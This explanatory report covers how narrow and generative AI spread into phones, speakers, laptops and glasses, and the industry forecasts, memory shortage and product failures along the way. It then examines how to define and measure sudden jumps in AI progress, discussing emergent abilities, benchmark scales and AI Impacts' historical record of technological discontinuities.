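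## Did AI reach everyday devices, and was it narrow?

Few people install a language model on a phone themselves, as Krause did. Most use the AI the manufacturer built in or download a chat app. The first half of the forecast, that narrow AI would fill phones and household gadgets, was already coming true when people made it around 2020. The general-purpose models that have arrived in these devices since 2023 are harder to reconcile with the forecast.

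### Narrow AI by 2020

A phone's small lens collects little light, so a single photo taken at dusk comes out dark and grainy. Google added Night Sight to its Pixel phones in 2018 to fix this. When the owner presses the shutter, it takes up to fifteen short exposures, lines them up, averages them to reduce the grain and uses a trained model to correct the colours.

Keyboards used very small neural networks. In 2018, Google researchers described the network that suggested the next word on Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. It had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as the language model Apple now runs on phones. It could suggest "you" after "thank", but it couldn't answer a question or shorten a paragraph.

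Voice assistants handled more kinds of request, though only from a fixed list. An Amazon Echo speaker used a small network to detect the word "Alexa", then sent the next few seconds of sound to Amazon's servers. There, one model turned the sound into text, and another matched the text to an "intent" that engineers had prepared and filled in the details. "Set a timer for ten minutes" became the intent *set timer* with the detail *ten minutes*. If a request matched no intent, the speaker played an apology. Even so, 46% of American adults said they used a voice assistant in a 2017 Pew Research Center survey. By January 2020, about 60 million American adults owned a smart speaker, according to a survey by NPR and Edison Research.

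Some watches checked the wearer's pulse for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. In an Apple-funded study published in 2019, Stanford researchers followed 419,297 people who wore such watches. Over about four months, 0.52% of them received a warning. Of those who then wore a medical heart monitor and sent it back, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The other warnings were not necessarily false, because atrial fibrillation can come and go.

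By early 2024, the overwhelming majority of phones on sale had chips that supported some AI, according to *The Future of Next-Gen AI Smartphones* (2024) by the market research firm IDC. Phones had by then been using AI to process language and improve photographs for nearly a decade. IDC gave no percentage, but its finding fits Gartner's forecast of 80% for 2022.

### Phones that can run generative AI

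In the second half of 2023, phones went on sale with processors designed to run generative AI, which creates text, images or sound, and market researchers began to count them as a new category. *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) puts these phones at 36% of shipments in 2025 and forecasts 45% in 2026 and 52% in 2027. The Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES expects them to pass half sooner. In July, *AI phones could exceed half of smartphone shipments by 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that they might do so by 2027, but in November *AI由手機延伸到眼鏡等行動裝置* (DIGITIMES, 2026) moved the date to 2026.

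The firms do not all count the same phones as AI phones. In Counterpoint Research's podcast *GenAI* (2024), one of the company's directors said there was "a lot of confusion" in the industry about what an AI phone was.

| Firm | What counts | Its figures |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, February 2024 | An NPU that performs at least 30 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers | 51 million in 2023, 234 million in 2024, 912 million in 2028 |
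| Gartner (2025), September 2025 | An NPU that can run small language models, including in phones under $350 | 260 million in 2024, 369 million in 2025, 559 million in 2026 |
| Counterpoint Research, June 2026 | Use of large pre-trained generative models to create content or to do tasks that depend on context | 36% in 2025, 45% in 2026, 52% in 2027 |

IDC's test measures chip speed. Its analysts admitted that any such threshold would keep changing, since engineers can compress a model to fit a weaker phone. Gartner's test is looser, and a $300 phone can pass it. Counterpoint Research's definition, in *Memory At The Edge* (2025), describes what the phone does for its owner and doesn't specify where the model runs. The pioneers named in that report include Motorola, whose AI features relied on servers run by the search company Perplexity.

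The choice of definition made little difference in 2024, when IDC's and Gartner's shipment estimates were within about 10% of each other. The 2025 estimates differed more. Counterpoint's share implies roughly 450 million phones, about 80 million more than Gartner's figure, even though Gartner counts cheap phones that Counterpoint's category does not yet include.

A rising share can also mislead, because it depends on how many other phones are sold. Counterpoint expects total shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 to 1.08 billion, which implies about 1.25 billion in 2025. On those totals, shipments of generative-AI phones grow only from 450 million to 486 million, while shipments of all other phones fall by about 210 million. If the market stayed at its 2025 size, 486 million phones would be 39% of it, so around six of the nine points that the category gains in 2026 come from falling shipments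 of other phones. DIGITIMES similarly expects 300 million fewer phones to ship in 2027 than in 2025, with the entire loss among models without generative AI.

Counterpoint Research now expects generative-AI phones to take a much larger share of the market in 2027 than it forecast in 2024, but slightly fewer of them to ship. Its 2024 forecast was 43% of the market, or about 550 million phones. It now expects 52%, but it also expects total shipments to fall by another 6% in 2027, so that share comes to about 530 million phones.

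### The memory shortage

Phones use LPDDR, a kind of working memory designed to save battery power. Some AI servers now use it too. *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2026), from TrendForce, a firm that tracks the memory industry, describes AI servers as consuming it on a massive scale. Suppliers prefer to sell to AI server customers because they pay more, so phone makers have to bid for what is left.

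Contract prices for phone memory rose by 50 to 80% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：全球智慧型手機2Q26出貨年減15.4%* (2026). Together, these rises multiplied the price by between 2.25 and 3.24. By August, memory cost nearly four times as much as a year earlier and accounted for more than 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026).

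Makers of cheap phones cannot absorb this. In 2025, companies shipped 173 million phones priced under $100. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments in that price range fell by almost 60% from a year before. Xiaomi, which sells many inexpensive models, shipped 26% fewer phones that quarter, while Apple shipped 15% more. IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by 27.6% in 2026, to $581.

The third quarter was worse. Counterpoint counted a 20% year-on-year fall in shipments, to the lowest level in fourteen years (Singh, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*, 2026). IDC counted a 22% fall, to 255.3 million phones, and expects no recovery before 2028 (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). For the whole year, IDC forecast a fall of 16.7%, to just over 1 billion phones, while Counterpoint kept its forecast at 13.9% in November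 (IANS, *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026*, 2026). Counterpoint had expected the market to be past its low by then, and its analyst Yang Wang blamed AI and server demand for the delay.

The shortage also explains why generative AI has stayed in expensive phones. Counterpoint says the extra memory that a language model needs keeps their wholesale price above $400. TMTPost's *Global Average Smartphone Memory Hits 8.4GB by December 2025* (2026), a news item based on Counterpoint's data, reports that the average phone had 8.4 GB of memory at the end of 2025, and phones over $600 had about 11 GB. In 2024, IDC called 16 GB the minimum for a new AI phone, so manufacturers have managed with less than its analysts thought necessary. They have also started to cut the memory in their basic models.

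In September 2025, before the shortage took hold, Gartner expected AI phones to get cheaper. Dividing its spending forecasts by its unit forecasts gives an average price of $940 in 2024, $807 in 2025 and $704 in 2026. The forecast relied on many inexpensive AI phones, which manufacturers can no longer make at a profit. Counterpoint predicted in 2025 that buyers would expect generative AI as a basic feature at most prices by 2030. It may still be right, since smaller models need less memory, but much depends on when supply recovers. *Memory At The Edge* also argued that future phones might need 32 GB or more. Micron, which sells memory, distributes that paper, so there is some reason to doubt its estimates of how much memory people need.

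### Laptops, glasses and speakers

AI laptops have followed a similar course to AI phones. In 2024 Microsoft set a standard for what it calls Copilot+ PCs, which must have an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second and at least 16 GB of memory. Gartner, whose broader definition of an AI PC includes any computer with an NPU, forecast in August 2025 that 78 million would ship that year, 31% of the market, and 143 million in 2026, or 55%. The forecast predates the worst of the memory shortage, so the number for 2026 is probably too high. Buyers may not have wanted the AI anyway. At a trade show in January 2026, a Dell product manager said that customers were not choosing computers for their AI and that the term probably confused them.

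Sales of smart glasses are growing faster, but from a very low starting point. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, sold about 2 million pairs between October 2023 and the end of 2024 and more than 7 million in 2025. The wearer can take photos, listen to music, or ask about whatever is in view, and the glasses send harder questions through the phone to Meta's servers. The 2025 sales were less than 1% of the number of phones sold that year.

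The biggest change in the home has been to speakers people already owned. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant that uses large language models, including Amazon's own and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon counted more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide at the time, and because the models run on servers, it could offer Alexa+ on most existing Echo speakers. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on its home speakers later that year. A speaker bought in 2020 as a narrow device can therefore become a general-purpose one overnight, with no change in shipment counts.

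### Owning a capable device and using it

Evidence about how much people use these features is weaker than the shipment figures, and most of it is discouraging for the manufacturers. In December 2024, SellCell, a price-comparison site for used phones, surveyed about 2,000 Americans whose phones had Apple's or Samsung's AI features. Among them, 73% of iPhone owners and 87% of Samsung owners said the features added little or no value. Apple had released its first features only that October, so iPhone owners had barely had time to form habits. In a 2025 survey by the technology site CNET, 11% of American phone owners said AI features would persuade them to upgrade, while price and battery life mattered far more.

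Both surveys are older than the current assistants, but analysts were reporting the same problem in 2026. Counterpoint found in June that generative AI had "yet to give consumers a compelling reason to upgrade". It also noted a clear gap, without giving a figure, between phones that can run AI features and phones whose owners use them regularly. DIGITIMES's *從GenAI到Agentic AI 智慧型手機產業蓄勢重啟下一波典範轉移* (2026) reports that generative AI, like 5G before it, has spread quickly without reviving phone sales. Gartner's Ranjit Atwal said in 2025 that most people still used text or touch for everything and asked little of voice assistants.

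The use of chat apps shows that many people want AI on their phones. In September, OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, more than the number of phones Counterpoint expects companies to ship in all of 2026. In October, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two totals can't be added, because many people use both apps and a monthly count is easier to reach than a weekly one. Some of these people also use the apps on a computer. But both totals are far larger than any usage manufacturers have shown for their built-in features.

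A chat app does its calculations in a data centre, so it needs only a screen and a connection, and it works on an $80 phone that analysts would not call an AI phone. Counting AI-capable devices therefore understates how many people use AI on their devices, though it overstates how much they use AI that runs on the device itself. The disappearance of very cheap phones could also do more to keep poorer people away from AI than the $400 threshold does.

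### Humane's AI Pin

Some companies tried to sell AI as a separate device. The best-funded was Humane, a San Francisco startup led by two former Apple employees, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, who raised more than $230 million. Their AI Pin, which reached buyers in April 2024, was a small square that attached to the wearer's clothes with a magnet. It had a camera, a microphone and a speaker, but no screen. Instead, a laser projected green text onto the wearer's palm. The wearer tapped the Pin and spoke, and it sent the request over a mobile network to language models on servers, then replied aloud. The Pin cost $699, plus $24 a month for the connection and the AI.

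Reviewers found that Humane's AI Pin often took several seconds to answer and was often wrong. It overheated, its battery ran down quickly, and the text it projected onto the palm was almost invisible in sunlight. At first it couldn't set a timer, which an Echo had done for years. In June 2024, Humane told customers to stop using the charging case because its battery might catch fire. In August, The Verge reported from internal sales data that customers had returned more Pins than they had bought since May. Humane had shipped about 10,000 and hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year. In February 2025, HP bought the company's software, patents and much of its staff for $116 million, and ten days later Humane switched off the servers. Every Pin stopped working as an assistant, and only people who had bought one in the previous three months or so could get a refund.

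The language models of 2024 made many mistakes, but these alone don't explain the Pin's failure, since ChatGPT made similar ones and was gaining users rapidly. On a phone, someone can skim a long answer, spot the error and try again in a few seconds, while a Pin owner had to wait for the reply and then listen to all of it. The Pin also had the heat and battery limits of AI on phones, in a much smaller case. Nearly everyone who could afford one already had a phone that did the same things faster. Ray-Ban's glasses, which offer many of the same functions, use the phone's connection and are still worth wearing when the AI is no help.

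### General-purpose models in narrow features

In a 2023 table, Morris and colleagues classed Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as narrow systems and Gemini as a general one. Three years later, Gemini is part of Siri. According to Counterpoint, it also underlies Samsung's Galaxy AI and the AI on phones that the big Chinese brands sell abroad. In China, those brands use their own models. By 2024, OPPO had one with 180 billion parameters and Xiaomi was developing one with 13 billion. Apple and Samsung also still run their own AI on the phone itself, though Apple trained its models using distillation from Gemini.

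Assistants have changed in design as well as size. In an assistant built around a language model, the model receives the owner's words and a list of actions that apps allow, such as searching email or drafting a message. It then selects which actions to use and in what order, so the assistant does not have to match each request to a prepared intent. If the owner asks it to tell their sister when to be at the airport, it can find the booking, read the landing time and write the text. For Siri to do this in 2018, an engineer would have had to anticipate the request. The phone's manufacturer still limits the new assistants by deciding which apps and data the model can reach, and Counterpoint expects companies to compete mainly on those decisions from now on.

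There is still a good case that the forecast was right about "narrow". Face recognition, autofocus and heart-rate warnings still run on networks that do one job. Many newer features also do one job, whatever model they run on. Someone who erases a stranger from a photo is using a single-purpose tool, much like Night Sight. Counterpoint lists photo editing and live translation first among the features in which Samsung and Google lead, and Deloitte's 2019 list also included photographs and translation. If most people also use the new Siri for timers and weather, then everyday use has changed much less than the technology.

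This argument works for built-in features but not for chat apps. More than a billion people use chat apps each week for whatever they need, from tax questions to bedtime stories, so the apps are general-purpose in use as well as in design. None of the widely quoted device forecasts from around 2020 centred on such a product. Chat apps are not narrow, though they are still some way from general AI, as the missing long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' scores shows.

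General-purpose models also make new narrow features easier to build. In 2018, a company that wanted its phones to summarise voicemail had to collect examples and train a network for that purpose. Now its engineers can often write an instruction for a model already on the phone. The number of features can therefore grow quickly even in a year when research has produced nothing new, so it is a poor guide to the pace of research.

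One early forecast, from Gartner in 2018, looked beyond narrow tools. It described a "Digital Me", a phone that acts for its owner, which is roughly what manufacturers now mean by "agentic" AI. Samsung has an early lead in putting agentic AI into phones, according to Counterpoint, and Apple has rebuilt Siri to use personal context and manage daily tasks. In 2025, however, Gartner still described the proactive companion as a future development.

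## What counts as a sudden jump, and how is one measured?

To tell whether AI research advances steadily or in jumps, researchers need a measure of ability, a record of how it has changed, and a rule for deciding when a new result is too far above the record to be part of the same trend. Arguments about "sudden" progress often lack all three, and people use the word to mean different things. Shipment figures and counts of new features cannot show whether the research is advancing steadily or in jumps.

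### Four kinds of suddenness

Suppose researchers test the best AI system once a year on some kind of work, and a score of 100 means it does the work as well as a skilled person. These invented scores show steady progress and four patterns that people might call sudden.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
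| Jump in level | 10 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Trend break | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Fast but continuous growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Early arrival | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

In the jump, one advance adds 50 points in year 4, and progress then returns to 10 points a year. In the trend break, the pace triples in year 4 and stays at that rate. Under fast but continuous growth, the score doubles every year, so the yearly gains get bigger but the growth rate stays the same. In the early-arrival row, AI improves by only 10 points a year but matches people in year 5 because it started close to their level. AI reaches 100 by year 6 in all four patterns, so a forecast that it will soon match people does not imply a jump.

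Some writers use "discontinuous" for both jumps and trend breaks. Others reserve the word for a break with the past and stress how dramatic continuous growth can be. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbola, a curve that grows faster the higher it gets. The industrial revolution lies on this curve, although it looks sudden on a graph that covers millennia. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, expects AI to continue this pattern. Before anyone has AI that can double world output in a year, Christiano expects a period of years in which slightly weaker AI raises it by perhaps 50% a year, which would be extraordinarily fast growth but not a jump.

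A sudden jump comes with little warning, though it might alarm people into acting. Fast growth gives signs in advance but may leave legislators only months to respond. A company that kept its work secret for those months could gain a long lead even without a jump. Slow, steady progress leaves the most time, but people may get used to each change and fail to notice how far AI has come.

### A jump to general AI and an explosion after it

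In a long interview, Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, separated two events that older arguments about AI risk tended to merge (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). The first is a sudden jump from narrow to general AI. In this "brain in a box" scenario, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI stays narrow and changes little in the world for years, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone builds a single system with roughly the abilities of a person. The second event, which may or may not follow, is that system rapidly improving itself into something far more intelligent. Garfinkel thought that writers had discussed the second event at length but had mostly taken the first for granted.

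*Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry on the debate, uses Garfinkel's terms to distinguish the arrival of general AI in one leap ("sudden emergence") from explosive improvement after it arrives ("explosive aftermath"). It adds that people who predict a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which one they mean. Either could happen without the other, since general AI might arrive gradually and then improve explosively, or arrive in one leap and improve no faster than before.

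Garfinkel's main alternative to the brain in a box was a "smooth expansion", in which AI systems can do more tasks every year and individual systems become broader. The first system able to do everything a person can might already be much better than people at most of it, and many other capable systems would already exist. Garfinkel also doubted that AI would automate science in a single year. Making computer chips, for example, requires people to design circuits, plan factories and find materials, and AI might take over these tasks one at a time.

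The spread of chat apps fits a smooth expansion better than the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI stays narrow until the last moment. More than a billion people were using general-purpose models before anyone had built general AI. This does not rule out a jump from the models of 2026 to general AI, but it would start from a much higher level than the scenario assumed.

Explosive progress after AGI is developed need not be a jump either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes this point about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Each step would come only a little faster than the one before, so the growth would be continuous, but it could become so fast that people experienced it as a jump.

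### What "continuous" leaves out

A curve can be continuous and still impossible to predict. An S-shaped curve has no gaps, but someone who has seen only its flat beginning cannot tell when it will rise or where it will level off. A staircase with equal steps has a gap at every step, but anyone who has seen three steps can guess the fourth. Some participants in the debate therefore think the real disagreement is about whether future progress will resemble past progress. They would rather ask whether progress is regular or irregular than whether it is continuous.

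Both sides of the debate could agree that AI will follow a continuous curve and still expect general AI in different decades. A useful measure of jumps should therefore compare each new result with the best forecast based on earlier data, whatever the shape of the curve.

### Measuring a jump in years

The most developed measure of this kind comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which a research group wrote in 2019 for its study of past technologies. It sizes a jump by how many years of earlier progress the new result is ahead of the trend:

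size in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) ÷ previous yearly progress

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. If a new invention takes it to 800, the jump is (800 − 610) ÷ 2 = 95 years of progress at the previous rate.

Because of that subtraction, catching up after a pause does not count as a jump. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the size of the jump is zero. Similarly, progress that comes in regular steps never gets far ahead of its average trend.

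AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new result surprising. The group excludes the first appearance of anything, because going from zero scooters to one would count as infinite years of progress. It also avoids measures that nobody cares about, because a researcher can find a jump in almost anything by searching hard enough. For example, weekly seltzer deliveries to one street might jump after a household there discovers a cheap shop.

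The formula can be applied to chess programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and gave each an Elo rating, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games if there are no draws. The top rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. A year later, Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3238. That gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts describes it as a jump in 2007 of "a bit over five years". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives four years and dates the jump to 2008. Both seem to describe the same gain, but only the four-year figure subtracts the year that passed.

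Better software accounts for only part of the jump. The association introduced faster computers, with eight times the memory, at the same time as the new program, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Without those 120 points, the jump shrinks to about two years of progress. The top rating then barely moved for five years. At the end of 2013 it was 3241, slightly below the 3275 that the trend before 2008 would have predicted. The 2008 jump raised the level of chess AI but did not lastingly increase its pace of progress.

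### How the shape of the past changes the answer

The formula depends on the past trend, and often several curves fit the same data. Suppose a measure was 100 in 2000 and 200 in 2010, and a new invention takes it to 400 in 2012. A straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbola can all pass through the first two points.

| Reading of the past | Rule | Expected in 2012 | Would have reached 400 in | Size of jump |
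|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 10 a year | 220 | 2030 | 18 years |
| Exponential | Doubles every ten years | 230 | 2020 | 8 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2,000 ÷ (2020 − year) | 250 | 2015 | 3 years |

On a curved trend, yearly progress changes over time, so the last column shows how many years ahead of the trend the new value came. When the trend is read as exponential, this is the same as applying the formula to the logarithms of the values.

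The invention is the same in every row, but it passes the ten-year threshold only if past progress was linear. The hyperbola reaches infinity in 2020, so nothing that happened in 2012 could count as more than eight years early, even a millionfold improvement. People who expect AI to follow a hyperbola can therefore describe almost any advance as continuous, and their prediction is hard to test unless they specify the curve beforehand.

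The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend assumed. The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship launched in 1858, was far bigger than any earlier ship. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, if they had been growing hyperbolically.

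To limit this freedom, AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and favours exponential when in doubt. After two surprisingly large gains in a row, its researchers treat the data as starting a new, faster trend, to distinguish a change in trend from a series of jumps. These rules are sensible but still require judgement, particularly when there are few data points.

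AI's steep trends also make the ten-year threshold less suitable for AI than for bridges and ships. If a measure doubles every six months, a ten-year jump requires twenty doublings at once, or about a millionfold increase, and a sixteenfold jump counts as only two years. The threshold would miss AI advances that most people would consider enormous, so it makes more sense to report the size of each jump than whether it passes the threshold.

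### AI ability has no agreed scale

A chess rating has a clear meaning because it predicts who will win, but nobody has an equally good scale for AI ability in general. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing measure lacks equal steps, meaning that one more unit does not always represent the same amount of improvement. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal steps, since going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same increase as going from 2 to 3. Scores on a maths test can rank pupils, but they don't reliably measure how far apart the pupils are. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better.

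The same goes for single tests of AI. FrontierMath is a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, so a model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. As *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out, the model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

Combining many tests does not solve the problem. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI assumes that

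score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the test's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above. A rise from 27% to 50% is therefore worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two, but only because Epoch AI chose that curve. A different curve, made of straight lines, fits the data about equally well.

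Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. A more serious concern is that researchers design new tests to separate the newest models. Many tests written since 2024 involve reasoning, at which the newest models are strong, so the index could show faster progress partly because the tests changed. Lewis found that tests released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, but calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests may just be better, and the index may correctly allow for that.

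Time seems a more natural unit. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, and calls this the model's time horizon. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* accepts this as a natural measure, but Lewis does not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, yet it is only 1.3 doublings. Each additional 6% of METR's tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling, so the same results look like steady progress in test scores and explosive progress in minutes. Lewis suggests that the minutes grow so quickly because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

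Measuring jumps in years still requires choosing a scale on which to extend the past trend, even though the units of the original measure cancel out. Opus 4.6 would look far ahead of schedule if the trend were a straight line through the minutes, but much less unusual if the line were drawn through the doublings.

The argument weakens claims about how much AI has improved more than claims that a result was surprising. To detect a break with the past, forecasters need a measure that was regular enough to predict, even if its steps are unequal. If models had followed a straight line on the ECI for years and the next one scored far above it, something would have changed, even if nobody could tell how much more capable the model was. Forecasters would still have to check that the tests had not changed.

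Some comparisons need no scale. Researchers can say which of two models is better at a task and how many months apart they came out, which is all they need to measure how far phone-sized models lag behind the frontier. People can also rank differences when one is obviously larger. Lewis notes that the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and that the gap with North Korea is clearly wider, though nobody could put a reliable number on either gap.

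Lewis prefers to ask narrower questions and measure the answers in their natural units, such as the number of cyberattacks or the price customers pay for a better model. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary because people already care about unemployment and income. But these figures arrive late and depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI, so they are a poor way to detect a jump in research as it happens.

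### Steady improvement that looks sudden

Even on a measure with perfectly clear units, gradual progress can look like a jump. Suppose that an assistant on a phone has to take 50 steps to book a family holiday, and one mistake ruins the booking. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

chance of completing the task = p⁵⁰

| Success on each step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
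|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

When the assistant's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90%, it has improved a lot, but its success rate on 50-step tasks barely changes. When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, success on those tasks goes from about one in 200 to three in five. On the 5-step task, the same improvement takes success from 59% to 95%, which looks much less abrupt. Someone who saw only the 50-step results would report a breakthrough, even though they could have predicted it by counting errors per step.

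Real tasks are less strict than this. An assistant may go back and correct the wrong dates, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. Mistakes also tend to cluster, since misreading the request will cause errors in many steps. But as long as a task requires many correct steps and allows few errors, small gains in reliability will produce large gains in completed tasks.

### Emergent abilities

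This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got almost every answer wrong, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

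In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring. The usual rule accepts a sum only if every digit is right, so accuracy on a long answer is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits. When they scored GPT-3 models by how many symbols would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they found that small models sometimes got the whole answer right, which a short test could easily miss.

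In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules that give either full credit or none. To show that the scoring rule alone could be responsible, they produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict rule. They did not claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

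Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete. They agreed that an all-or-nothing score could hide gradual gains, but they had also seen sharp improvements on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of digits.

Later experiments gave each side some support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, the average error in predicting the next token during training. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. This happened even with scores that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every sudden jump.

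A sharp rise may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a particular task and found that the ability to do it appeared at a lower level of general skill than it otherwise would. By measuring how far this threshold moved with the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without the extra training. That is a modest range, since developers can cover it in a single new generation of models.

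None of these experiments directly measures a jump over time, because they compare models by size, computing power or loss instead of by date. If developers increase the size of their models gradually, an ability that appears at 13 billion parameters may develop over several releases. If they skip from a small model to one a hundred times larger, even an ability that improves smoothly with size will seem to appear suddenly.

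An abrupt rise caused by all-or-nothing scoring can still be a real change for users, even when the underlying improvement is gradual. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. The family with the 50-step holiday would have no reason to use an assistant that succeeds once in 200 attempts, but might well try one that succeeds three times in five.

How reliable AI must be to be useful depends on the task. A mathematician can use a system that fails 99 times out of 100 if a computer can check each proof quickly, while an assistant that spends its owner's money needs to be right almost every time. Steady improvement in the same model could therefore transform mathematics years before people trusted it to book a holiday, and each change would look sudden to the people it affected.

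## How often has technology jumped, and would general AI be an exception?

If most technologies improve gradually, people who expect AI to jump need a reason to think AI is different. In 2015, researchers at AI Impacts began collecting cases of sudden progress, from pyramids to superconductors, to find out how rare they are. Grace (2020) summed up the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

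### The historical record

Researchers at AI Impacts asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They gathered about ninety suggestions and still had about fifty to examine in December 2019. For each case they examined, they looked for a measure with usable records. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a 1793 machine that removed the seeds from cotton, they collected figures on how many pounds one person could clean in a day.

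Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the article and 38 at the end, and the group's main page also has 38. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and five were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 put some measure at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for this to be very surprising. These are the ten largest clear cases:

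| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a passenger | 351 |
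| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one clear jump of over a century, though some of the records go back thousands of years. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

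Even 1% is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for likely cases. AI Impacts calls its figures a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so an average over millennia may understate the rate for modern technology, unless older jumps are missing from the records. The data also contain errors, and the researchers had to judge whether a jump was "clear". Grace expected many details to change with more work but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

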